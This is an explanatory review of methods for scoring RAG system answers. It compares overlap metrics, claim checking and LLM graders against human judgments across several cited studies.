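The travel reference contains two claims, the 30-day deadline and the manager's signature. An answer with only the deadline has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. An answer with the signature and a 90-day deadline scores 0.5 on all three. A developer can see from the individual checks which fact was missing or wrong. Ru and colleagues also check whether each claim that the reference doesn't support appears in the retrieved passages. If the 90 days came from a passage about booking flights, the generator used irrelevant text. If no passage contains the number, the generator made it up.

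Ragas has a similar metric, *Factual Correctness*, but it calculates recall differently. It divides the number of supported claims in the system's answer by that number plus the number of reference claims the answer missed. Suppose the reference has two claims, and the answer covers one of them in three small statements. Ragas' recall is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, while Ru and colleagues' is 0.5.

The score also depends on how finely Ragas splits each sentence into claims, which the user can choose. One of its example sentences calls Albert Einstein a German theoretical physicist, credits him with the theory of relativity and mentions his work on quantum mechanics. Ragas can count this as one claim or three. If only the nationality were wrong, precision would be 0 with one claim and 0.67 with three.

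The library's older metric is a weighted average of claim F1 and the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference. In an example from Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, the reference says that Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany, and the answer says 1879 in Spain. One claim matches, one is false and one is missing, so the claim F1 is 0.5. The similarity can still be high for a false answer like this one, because the two sentences are nearly identical. It can also lower the score of a right answer, as when an answer that differs from its reference mainly in writing "Jan" for "January" gets 0.95.

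Answer Correctness needs three calls to the grader per answer, compared with two for Answer Accuracy, and uses many more tokens. Muhamed objects to claim checking because it takes a lot of compute and mistakes accumulate. For example, if the model drops a claim while splitting the text, that claim is never checked. He instead uses a single Llama 70B model to grade the whole answer.

### The four warranty answers again

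The table shows the scores that the rubrics imply for the warranty answers. A real grader could depart from them.

| Answer | Right? | Answer Accuracy | Claim precision | Claim recall | Claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the warranty lasts three years | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| According to the documents provided, the warranty lasts two years from the date of purchase | Yes | 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
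| you are covered for 24 months | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two years | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods rank every right answer above the wrong one, which none of the overlap metrics did. The long answer is harder to grade because it adds "from the date of purchase", which the reference does not mention. A grader that treats the addition as harmless scores the answer 4 both times, while one that applies PyTorch Geometric's wording literally scores it 2 both times. The addition also lowers claim precision to 0.5, although it may well be true.

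Differences in length therefore also limit claim F1, with length counted in claims instead of words. If the reference has one claim and a correct answer has five, F1 is at most 2/(1 + 5), or 0.33. Ru and colleagues reduced the problem by expanding short reference answers into long ones, using GPT-4 for six of their ten subject areas, but any mistake GPT-4 made becomes part of the reference. Without such expanded references, claim recall is a better measure of whether the user got the needed information, and precision is useful mainly for flagging additions that someone should check.

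The score of 1 for "two years" assumes that the model splitting the text into claims is given the question. Ragas' Factual Correctness takes only the answer and the reference as inputs, and "two years" isn't a complete claim without the question.

### Graders without a reference answer

Reference answers are slow to write and don't exist for new user questions, so some graders compare the answer with the retrieved passages instead. Ragas' Response Groundedness uses two prompts, and in response to each a language model rates how fully the passages support the answer as 0, 1 or 2. The ratings are then divided by 2 and averaged. Ru and colleagues' faithfulness score is the share of the answer's claims that the passages support.

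Such scores measure faithfulness to the retrieved text, not correctness. The 60-day deadline from last year's handbook gets full marks because the grader has only the old handbook to compare it with. If the retriever finds nothing useful and the model gives the right deadline from memory, the answer gets 0.

The grader for Response Groundedness doesn't receive the question either, so an accurate summary of the flight-booking rules would get full marks as a reply to the employee's question about travel claims. To catch such answers, Muhamed uses a separate relevance score, for which the grader receives only the question and the answer. A wrong answer can still pass both checks, as the one from the old handbook would.

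### Open-weight and hosted graders

The grader can also be an open-weight model. Han and colleagues tested 54 models as graders, and 43 of them were open-weight. The reasons for choosing an open-weight grader are largely the same as for an open-weight generator. Confidential text stays in-house, there is no charge per call, and the version stays fixed. Avoiding the charge per call matters more for grading, because each answer can take two or three calls.

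Hosted graders can change or become unavailable. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, an upgrade within one family of hosted models moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and the researchers lost access to another version midway through the study. Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive releases of the hosted MiniMax models as graders in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) and found no robust improvement from one to the next. If a company graded one generator in March and another in September, part of the difference in scores may come from a change in the grader.

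Upgrading an open-weight grader can also change its scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, a shift that recalibration could largely correct. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-rated 30% changed from the previous version. Recalibration cannot rank proposals that received identical scores. The shifts may be smaller when models mark short answers against a reference, which is a narrower task, but Zhang and Yang did not test this.

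The advantage of an open-weight grader is that its user decides when to upgrade and can rerun the old version. Re-marking all the saved answers with one version makes the scores comparable. If that costs too much, re-marking a small fixed sample can reveal a change. In the essay study, re-marking 20 essays caught four of five shifts. The same version may still give different verdicts on the same answer. Zhang and Yang's graders, which sampled their replies with some randomness, agreed with themselves across repeated runs at a weighted kappa of 0.86 to 0.93.

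### Who uses LLM graders

Brehme and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on RAG evaluation, based on a search in November 2024. Of these, 41 used LLM graders, nine used ROUGE-L and five used BLEU. Eleven approaches used human markers, and there is some overlap between the groups. Only six of the studies compared LLM graders with people.

By contrast, when Brehme and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from companies in their own network, eight said that people checked the answers, and two described automated evaluation. Only one of those two clearly used a language model to mark answers, because the other's system gave binary outputs that were easy to check. The interviews took place between April and June 2025, when most of the systems were still prototypes, so the figures may have changed since. The researchers suggest that companies lack test questions for their own field, which are expensive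 to write and soon go out of date. An LLM grader that measures correctness doesn't solve this, because it needs reference answers, as ROUGE does.

### The case for string matching

Some researchers avoid LLM graders. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how typing errors and rewordings in a question affect RAG systems. They scored answers with Match, which checks whether the output contains the reference answer. They chose Match because it is reproducible, isn't affected by changes in a grading model, and needs less computing.

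The amount of computation mattered because they ran more than 1,092 experiments. Twelve combinations of retriever and generator, five kinds of altered question and 3,368 questions of each kind give about 200,000 answers, and grading them with Answer Accuracy would take 400,000 grader calls. Keeping one version of an open-weight grader would have addressed the worry about the model changing, but it would not have reduced the computation.

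Match also suited their data better than it would suit most company documents. They chose Natural Questions and HotpotQA partly because the reference answers are a few keywords, which a correct answer is likely to repeat. They mainly wanted to know how much scores changed when the question changed. If Match wrongly rejects the same share of correct answers before and after, the relative change in the score is still right. That share changes if a reworded question makes the model phrase its answers differently, for example by writing "24 months" where it used to write "two years".

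An evaluation can also combine string matching with an LLM grader. Two of the studies in the review by Brehme and colleagues tried exact match first and called a language model only when that failed. This saves calls at little risk, because an answer identical to the reference rarely needs further checking. But exact match rarely succeeds when the generator writes in full sentences, so nearly every answer still goes to the grader.

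## Studies that compare the metrics with human marks

Measuring how often the overlap metrics misjudge real answers requires human marks. For *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues hired graduate students to mark 1,200 answers from Flan-T5, Alpaca, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Each model had answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, with retrieved passages in the prompt. The students judged 961 answers right and 239 wrong.

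Exact match accepted only 22% of the right answers and one of the 239 wrong ones. F1 with a pass mark of 0.5 accepted 39% of the right answers and 3.8% of the wrong ones. (The paper also gives 39% as the share of right answers that F1 rejected, but half of the right answers had an F1 of 0.33 or less, so that share must be at least half.) Adlakha and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each answer was correct, given the question and the reference answer. It accepted 89% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones.

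These rates imply that exact match agreed with people on about 37% of the answers, F1 on about 50% and GPT-4 on about 89%. Marking every answer correct would have agreed with people on 80%. Exact match and F1 almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected most of the correct ones, usually because the model's answer was longer than the reference.

### Correlations on single answers

Four models are too few for a meaningful correlation between system averages, so the researchers compared metric scores with human marks across the 1,200 individual answers. The table gives Spearman's correlation for some of the metrics they tested. BLEU was not among the metrics. METEOR is an overlap metric that also gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word. BEM is a small model trained to predict whether two answers are equivalent.

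| Measure | Possible scores | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 or 1 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 to 1 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0 to 1 | 0.47 |
| METEOR | 0 to 1 | 0.48 |
| Strict recall | 0 or 1 | 0.53 |
| BEM | 0 to 1 | 0.54 |
| Token recall | 0 to 1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 as grader | 0 or 1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 as grader | 0 or 1 | 0.67 |

Token recall came within a point of GPT-3.5, although it only counts words. It costs nothing to run, and the study used it instead of GPT-4 for its larger comparison of models.

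The table makes the metrics with a continuous scale look worse than they are. People marked answers only right or wrong, and a score that can take many values can't correlate perfectly with two marks. If two answers are right and two are wrong, and a metric scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, it ranks both right answers above both wrong ones. Spearman's correlation is still only 0.89, because the metric gives different scores to answers that people marked the same. The highest possible correlation falls as the marks become more lopsided. With 961 right answers and 239 wrong ones, it is 0.69 for a metric that never gives two answers the same score. It is somewhat higher for F1 and ROUGE-L, which often give tied scores, and an LLM grader or exact match could reach 1.

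Part of the gap between ROUGE-L and GPT-4 therefore comes from the statistic. The acceptance rates don't have this problem, and GPT-4 still does much better than F1 on them.

### The metric can decide which model wins

Adlakha and colleagues then scored the four models on the full datasets and added a fifth, FiD. FiD is an older and much smaller model, trained separately on each dataset, so it had learned to answer in the same few words as the references. These are the results on the 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, in percent:

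| Model | Exact match | Token recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.57 | 54.45 | 53.93 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.16 | 54.03 | 50.62 |
| Alpaca | 8.84 | 48.82 | 19.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.41 | 57.98 | 16.22 |
| Llama 2 | 0.64 | 59.28 | 9.78 |

FiD beats Llama 2 by 46 points on exact match, but on token recall Llama 2 moves from last place to first and beats FiD by almost 5 points. Someone choosing a model by exact match alone would conclude that Llama 2 could hardly answer a question.

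The recall scores are much closer to the truth, but they don't settle whether Llama 2 or FiD is better. Nobody marked FiD's answers by hand. Wrong answers in the marked sample had an average recall of 0.23, and a model that writes more is more likely to match words in the reference by chance, which could explain some of Llama 2's 5-point lead. FiD also received 100 passages per question while the other models received eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

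The ranking of the models does not always depend on the metric. On HotpotQA, Flan-T5 came first on all three metrics, probably helped by having been trained on that dataset's training questions.

### Newer open-weight models and short references

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, made a similar comparison with eight open-weight models from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used reading-comprehension questions, which come with the passage that contains the answer, so no retriever was involved. They drew 200 questions and discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Two of the researchers then divided up the 1,288 answers to the remaining questions and marked them.

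The 39 discarded questions matter because if nearly a fifth of the references in a test set are wrong, every measure that relies on them will make mistakes, even an LLM grader that follows its instructions perfectly.

On the cleaned sample, the average Pearson correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Three open-weight graders had higher correlations, with 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. All these measures give only two marks, so the ceiling described above does not distort the comparison. Ho and colleagues tried six pass marks for F1, and the best, 0.3, gave a correlation of 0.45, still well below that of Mistral 7B.

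The figure for exact match is probably too low. Llama 3.1 70B matched the reference exactly on 61% of the questions from the Quoref dataset and 34% of those from the DROP dataset, but on none of the questions in the sample that people marked. Chance can't explain that, so the sample must contain an unusual number of questions on which exact match fails.

The averages also hide large differences between generators. The correlation of F1 with the human marks was 0.63 for answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.24 for answers by Mixtral 8x7B, which rarely gave only the answer phrase. Mixtral's exact match score on Quoref was 13.9%, seventh of the eight models. With the Qwen grader, which Ho and colleagues ran on the answers that failed exact match, Mixtral scored 81.2% and ranked third.

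The correlation between Qwen's grades and human marks was 0.90 on questions about numbers but 0.35 on questions about someone's job. The second figure is rough because only 72 of the marked answers were about jobs. In one case the reference was "actor" and the model listed five professions, including actor. Qwen marked this correct, but the human marker did not. They disagreed partly about what counts as correct, and a rubric that covered extra items in a list might have prevented this.

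### Arabic word forms and terse answers

Most of this evidence is in English. In *BALSAM*, Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) built a general test of language models in Arabic. It includes question answering and reading comprehension, though it isn't a RAG benchmark. At first they scored translation with BLEU and everything else with the sentence-by-sentence version of ROUGE-L. SILMA, a 9-billion-parameter model, ranked first, ahead of GPT-4o and far ahead of DeepSeek V3.

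They read samples of the answers to find out why. SILMA's answers were terse: when the reference was the single word for "Paris", SILMA gave just that word, while other models wrote 25 words or more. Arabic grammar also caused mismatches, because the definite article is attached to the noun, so "the book" is one word and does not match "book". SQuAD's method of deleting articles before comparing answers works in English because "the" is a separate word.

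Three people then marked answers from 22 models to about 20 questions in each category, on a scale from 0 to 3. With translation left out, SILMA fell from 1st to 18th and DeepSeek V3 rose from 16th to 4th. In question answering, the Arabic model Fanar had the highest average human mark, 2.70, and a ROUGE-L score of 0.14. SILMA's ROUGE-L score was 0.31, but its average human mark was only 1.83.

Al-Matham and colleagues tried to improve the overlap metrics by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the short answer from each long one before scoring. For question answering, this raised the correlation with human marks from 0.34 to 0.81 for ROUGE-L and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BLEU. For reading comprehension, the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.29 for ROUGE-L and from 0.30 to 0.01 for BLEU. When Gemini marked the extracted answers, its correlations with the human marks were 0.98 for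 question answering and 0.93 for reading comprehension.

The improvement in question answering is good evidence that ROUGE-L failed there more because of length than vocabulary. Extraction is less attractive as a practical method because it takes a language model call for every answer, which removes the main advantage of counting words, and the same model does better when it marks the answer directly. The researchers dropped the overlap metrics altogether.

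### One company, one system

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested which metrics work on internal documents at the French telecommunications company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the documents, including 15 that the documents did not answer. The system retrieved five passages per question, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Two people marked each answer from 1 to 5. A factual answer with too much or too little detail got 4, an unnecessary "I don't know" got 3 and a false answer got 2. Their marks correlated at 0.85.

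Brabant compared the average of the two marks with metrics from four software libraries: Ragas, DeepEval, Opik and RAGChecker, the claim-checking tool of Ru and colleagues. RAGChecker's metrics, especially claim recall, correlated very strongly with the human marks. METEOR, which many researchers consider obsolete, did surprisingly well. It gives credit for different forms of a word, which may matter more in French than in English. Faithfulness metrics did poorly, as one would expect, since they never use the reference answer.

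With so few questions, the order of the metrics is uncertain. If a metric's measured correlation is 0.6 on 96 answers, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.45 and 0.71. Brabant says the purpose was to try out the method, and does not present the results as a ranking.

RAGChecker has a retrieval metric, also called claim recall, which is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the retrieved passages. Its correlation with the marks people gave the system's answers was close to 0.7, which is surprisingly high because the calculation does not use those answers. A direct count of how much of the right text the retriever had found correlated at only 0.35. Brabant suspects that the RAGChecker metric partly reflects how easy a question is, or how easily a model can take the answer from the passages. Easy questions get better answers, so a metric that tracks ease will correlate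 with the marks.

A study that tests a metric on only one system's answers can find a strong correlation with human marks even if the metric is useless for choosing between systems. For example, a metric could ignore the answers and give 1 to every easy question and 0 to every hard one. On a test with five of each, system A gets all the easy questions and one hard one right, so its accuracy is 60%. The metric's correlation with the human marks for system A is 0.82, which most papers would call strong. System B gets all the easy questions and three hard ones right, so its accuracy is 80%, but the metric gives both systems 50%.

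Human marks for a second system make it possible to test whether a metric can distinguish between systems. Researchers can correlate the metric with the marks across systems separately for each question, then average the results. This method gives no credit to a metric that scores every system the same on a given question. Researchers can also show people two answers to the same question and check whether the metric gives a higher score to the one they prefer. Brabant recommends including at least two systems that resemble those the team will later compare, because the result depends on which systems are chosen.

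Question difficulty affects many published correlations to some degree. Ho and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each of eight generators and then averaged them. Adlakha and colleagues pooled answers from four models, which reduces the effect of question difficulty but doesn't remove it. The effect is probably small for exact match or F1, which depend directly on the answer, but harder to rule out for an LLM grader, which may be able to answer an easy question itself.

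### Choosing the better of two answers

Ru and colleagues compared the metrics with human preferences between pairs of answers. They paired eight RAG systems in all 28 possible ways and took one question for each pair in each of ten subject areas, which gave 280 pairs of answers. Two people compared each pair on correctness, choosing one of five options from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". For each metric, the researchers correlated the difference between its scores for the two answers with the human preference.

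Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Zeval*, reused the data to test a grader of their own, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to split an answer into claims and check them in a single pass. The Pearson correlations for correctness from both studies are:

| Measure | Ru and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.35 |
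| RAGChecker with a Llama 70B model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RAG-Zeval (7B) | not tested | 0.50 |
| The two human markers with each other | 0.64 | not reported |

BLEU agrees with the human marks better than ROUGE-L does in one column and worse in the other, although both columns use the same answers and marks. This is probably because the programs used different settings. A gap this size is too small to justify choosing one metric over the other.

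The gap between the overlap metrics and the claim-based graders is smaller here than in the study of short answers, perhaps partly because the references are long, so a full answer is penalized less for its length. The comparison could still favour LLM graders, because the annotators saw a GPT-4 critique comparing each answer with the reference and were asked to take it into account. Some of the agreement between the annotators and the LLM graders may therefore come from GPT-4's critiques.

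### BLEU at 0.86 and ROUGE-L at 0.90

Li and colleagues also report 0.86 for BLEU and 0.90 for ROUGE-L in a test of faithfulness. Each figure is the share of 50 questions on which the metric gave the more faithful of two answers a higher score, comparing both with a source passage instead of a reference answer. The figures are not correlations and do not measure correctness, so they do not contradict the results above.

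The questions come from WikiEval, a dataset that Es, James and colleagues (2023) made for *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the Ragas library. They picked 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, too recent for ChatGPT's training data at the time. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without. Two people then decided which answer was more faithful to the page, and agreed in about 95% of cases.

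Picking the right answer from a pair is easier than marking single answers, for several reasons. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The same model writes both answers, so they are less likely to differ in style. It writes one with the passage, whose words it tends to reuse, and the other without it, so it has to guess about an event that was not in its training data. The metric also needs no pass mark, since scores of 0.12 and 0.09 work as well as 0.9 and 0.1 if the right answer gets the higher one. In a RAG system, both answers come from models with the same passages, and the wrong one may differ by a single number.

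The result still deserves some weight, because ROUGE-L did as well as two methods that need much more computation. On the same task, counting a tie as half a success, Ragas scored 0.91 with Llama 3.1 70B as its grader, and another library, TruLens, scored 0.86. RAGChecker reached 0.96 with the same Llama model, and RAG-Zeval reached 0.99. With only 50 questions, the gap between BLEU and ROUGE-L is two questions, and the gap between ROUGE-L and RAGChecker is about three.

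Word overlap also has some support at the level of single answers. Adlakha and colleagues had people judge whether 544 answers were fully supported by the passage, and compared the verdicts with K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that occur in the passage. K-Precision had a correlation of 0.50 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 as a grader and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. Counting shared words takes little compute and is a reasonable first check for text that the model made up. It can't detect an outdated passage, and it is weak evidence of whether the employee with the travel claim got the right deadline.

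### How far a correlation carries over

A metric that correlates well with human marks on one dataset may correlate poorly on another. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Oro, Granata and colleagues (2024) had three people mark one RAG system's answers to 100 English questions about books and films and 50 Italian questions about asset management. BEM had a rank correlation with the marks of 0.74 on the book questions and 0.70 on the film questions, but only 0.21 on the Italian ones. The correlation for Ragas' Answer Correctness with GPT-3.5 as the grader fell from above 0.7 on the English questions to 0.05 on the Italian ones. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, it was 0.53 on the Italian questions.

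The language, subject and length of the answers all changed at once, so Oro and colleagues can't tell which caused the drop. The margin of error is also wide with only fifty questions. But a company with Italian financial documents would have chosen a poor metric if it had relied on the English results.

A metric can be good even if its correlation with human marks is low. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a RAG system in commercial use, had three people and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B mark the same 100 responses from 1 to 5. Qwen's marks differed from the average human mark by an average of 0.18 points on faithfulness and 0.17 on relevance, but the rank correlation was only 0.59 on faithfulness, compared with 0.78 on relevance. Nearly every response was faithful, with an average human mark of 4.78, so small differences of opinion were enough to change the ranking.

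If a new open-weight model answers 95% of a company's questions correctly, most of the variation that produces a high correlation with human marks is gone, and a metric will seem to have got worse even if it makes the same mistakes as before. There is evidence that overlap metrics also become less able to distinguish between answers as quality rises. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier work on text generation in which such metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to tell middling output from good. They also cite a comparison of summarization metrics whose confidence intervals were so wide that the metrics' reliability remained highly uncertain. Someone choosing between two strong models in late 2026 usually needs to compare high-quality answers, which the older studies covered least.

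## Experiments that test what an overlap score responds to

Comparing a metric with human marks shows how often the metric is wrong, but not which property of an answer affected the score. When one model replaces another, wording, length and correctness usually change at once. An experiment can change one and hold the others fixed.

*Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) tested metrics for comparing software requirements on 20 pairs of phrases that had the same meaning but shared only about half their words, and 20 pairs that had different meanings. BLEU averaged 65 out of 100 for the first group and 56 for the second, and ROUGE averaged 55 and 50. Twenty pairs are too few for precise figures, but with gaps this small, it would be hard to set a pass mark that accepts paraphrases and rejects everything else.

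### Answers to the wrong question

Another test is to score answers that can't be right. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, did this with a dataset of paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They answered each question with a random answer from the training data, written for a different question. These random answers, and answers that only repeated the question several times, could get higher ROUGE-L scores than the system whose 2020 paper introduced the name RAG.

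Their own retrieval system led the public ranking for this dataset and scored higher on ROUGE-L than answers written by people. But in direct comparisons, volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, and ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.42 to 24.20. The volunteers hardly noticed a difference either. They preferred the answers based on the retrieved documents 40% of the time and the others 33%, and called the rest a tie. The generator was making little use of its documents, partly because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. ROUGE-L therefore gave the right result here, although it gave the wrong one for the human answers.

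### Five open-weight models on Reddit questions

*RECOM* applies the same idea to more metrics and more recent models. It uses five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Granite, Falcon and Llama families. The researchers collected questions posted on the Reddit forum AskReddit in September 2025, after all five models had finished training. They dropped every question that at least one model declined to answer, which left 11,528.

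The references were Reddit users' direct replies to each question, with a median of 14 per question. For BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the researchers compared an answer with each reply and kept the best score. For cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of whole texts, they averaged over the replies.

They then shuffled each model's answers, pairing each question with the answer to a different one, and scored them again. Shuffling keeps the length and style of the answers the same, so any drop in the score must come from the content. The table lists the models from tersest to wordiest. All scores are out of 100, and the BERTScore figures are rescaled because the raw scores cluster around 85.

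| Model | Average words | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore precision | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.9 | 22.10 | 3.78 | 6.37 | 21.09 | 27.08 | 28.81 |
| Falcon3 10B | 15.1 | 22.63 | 3.73 | 7.21 | 21.78 | 25.41 | 28.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 21.67 | 2.69 | 6.16 | 18.08 | 19.11 | 28.63 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 21.09 | 2.26 | 5.37 | 16.72 | 16.88 | 28.71 |
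| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 22.04 | 2.50 | 5.72 | 17.38 | 16.65 | 29.20 |
| Shuffled answers (average) | same | 16.56 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 12.27 | 9.53 | 4.69 |

Answers shuffled across questions kept about three quarters of their BLEU-1 score, because unrelated English texts still share words such as "the" and "to". They kept only a quarter of their ROUGE-2 score, because unrelated texts share fewer pairs of consecutive words.

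The five models' BLEU-1 scores span 1.5 points, while their shuffled scores span 2 points, from 15.55 to 17.55, with Llama's the highest. Llama's 0.4-point lead over Mistral could therefore come entirely from words that would have matched the replies to any question.

The ranking also depends on the metric. Llama is third on BLEU-1, fourth on ROUGE-L, last on BERTScore precision and first on cosine similarity. Among the overlap metrics alone the changes are smaller. Falcon and Qwen take the top two places on all four in the table, and Granite is always last. (The paper's text puts Qwen first on ROUGE-2, but its own table has Falcon ahead.)

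### Right topic and better answer

The paper separates two properties of a metric. Validity is how well the metric tells real answers from shuffled ones, and discriminative power is how well it tells a better system from a worse one. Both can be expressed as Cohen's d, the average difference between two sets of scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. With 11,528 questions, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so it is useful to measure their size.

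Cosine similarity was best at the first task, with a d of about 2, but it gave all five models nearly the same score (d below 0.1 for every pair). BERTScore precision was weaker at the first task, with a d of about 0.8, but seemed best at telling the models apart, with differences of up to 0.63. BLEU and ROUGE fell in between. Models differed by at most 0.14 on BLEU-1 and 0.40 on ROUGE-L, where the largest gap was between Falcon and Granite.

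A useful metric has to pass the first test, but passing it isn't enough. The answer "the warranty lasts three years" is on the right topic and would easily outscore a shuffled answer about flight bookings, even though it is wrong.

### How much of the ranking is length

In the table, BERTScore precision falls almost steadily as the answers get longer. To find out how much of the difference between models came from length, the researchers pooled all the answers from the five models, fitted a straight line that predicts the score from the number of words, and subtracted the prediction from each score. On BERTScore precision, the largest difference between models was then only 0.09, compared with 0.63 before the adjustment. On BERTScore F1 it shrank to 0.11, about a fifth of the original 0.53. The largest difference barely changed for MoverScore, another embedding metric (0.37 to 0.34), so length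 doesn't explain every difference.

They used one line for all the models because a separate line for each would have removed the models' averages, and with them any difference in quality. If the terser models also gave better answers, the adjustment would still remove some of that real difference along with the effect of length.

ROUGE-L shows a similar pattern, with the two models that give the shortest answers scoring well above the other three. Length affects the scores even though the replies average 19 words, which is much closer to the length of the answers than a two-word reference would be.

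### Three LLM graders on the same answers

The researchers also had three open-weight models, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and Yi 1.5 34B, grade the answers to 1,000 of the questions. Each model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for faithfulness, the paper's term for how well an answer reflected the views in the Reddit replies. On relevance, real answers averaged between 4.07 and 4.59, depending on the grader, and shuffled ones about 1.2. The graders therefore distinguished real answers from shuffled ones much better than any overlap metric did.

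The graders' scores barely separated the five models, however. On the scale for reflecting the replies, the largest difference between any two models was 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the grader. On relevance, the largest difference was 0.40 to 0.57, but the graders gave higher marks to the models that wrote more. ROUGE-L and BERTScore precision favoured the models that wrote less, so length affected both kinds of measure, in opposite directions.

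The models may have been about equally good, in which case a measure that separates them would be wrong. The measures may also have missed real differences. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they had no human ratings of the answers. A test with models of clearly different quality would help to settle this.

### What carries over to RAG

The study used no retrieval, and most of its questions ask for opinions, such as "What is the least stressful job?" An answer that matches the replies is popular but not necessarily correct, so the study can't show how often ROUGE misjudges a factual answer. Its figures for shuffled answers also won't apply to other test sets. If the reference is "London, England", an answer to another question will rarely contain either word, so the shuffled score will probably be close to 0. The score will probably be much higher for questions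 about one company's warranties, where most answers share the same vocabulary.

A developer can still use the shuffling method by pairing a system's saved answers with the wrong questions and scoring them again, without any human marks or new answers. If most of the ROUGE score remains, small differences between models on that test set are not worth acting on.

Length also affects scores in studies closer to RAG. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, found a correlation of −0.37 between BERTScore and the length of the answer relative to the reference. A claim-based grader showed almost no correlation with length, because it reduced long answers to roughly the same number of claims as short ones. Mistral Large 3 and GPT-OSS 120B ranked high with that grader and low on BERTScore. But the two rankings disagreed only for six models, whose answers were on average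 more than three times as long as the references, and were consistent for the other 33. Developers comparing models that write about as much as the references may see little distortion.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied answer length by having a RAG system answer 50 questions three times, once in a single short sentence, once with no instruction about length and once in detail. A GPT-5.1 grader gave the detailed answers the lowest faithfulness scores, 0.18 below the short ones. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored highest. The reversal is hard to interpret because the experiment deliberately varied length. The unadjusted scores suit users who care whether an answer contains any unsupported statement, and the adjusted scores can serve those who care about the share of supported statements per amount of text.

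### One summary as the reference

An earlier study by much the same team shows how strongly the choice of reference affects BLEU. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, used AskReddit questions from the same month and the same limit of 50 words per answer. But instead of comparing each answer with every reply, they had Llama 3.1 8B summarise the replies and used the summary as the only reference. These are the results for 11,515 questions:

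| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 9.13 | 99.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.71 | 14.28 | 99.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.17 | 19.97 | 99.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.58 | 18.81 | 99.47 |

With a single summary as the reference, the highest BLEU-1 score was 13 times the lowest, but with many separate replies as references, the five models scored within 7% of each other. Llama and Mistral appear in both studies. Llama scored 23% higher than Mistral with the single summary and 2% higher with the separate replies. Llama wrote the summaries, which may have raised its score.

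The main cause is probably BLEU's brevity penalty. One of the summaries printed in the paper has 87 words. Even if every word matches, a 25-word answer to that question can get a BLEU-1 of at most exp(1 − 87/25), or 8.4%, and a 15-word answer at most 0.8%. ROUGE-1 has no brevity penalty, and the best model's ROUGE-1 score was only about twice the worst model's.

Krishnappa and colleagues' own examples cast doubt on their view that low BLEU with 99% cosine similarity is evidence that the models kept the meaning and changed the words. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model chose the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the summary did not mention, and its answer had a cosine similarity of 99.52%. A bare list of office words in reply to another question got 97.95%. The study did not test shuffled answers, so its results don't show how far 99% is above chance. The later study,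 which used a different embedding model, found a similarity of about 29% for real answers and 5% for shuffled ones.

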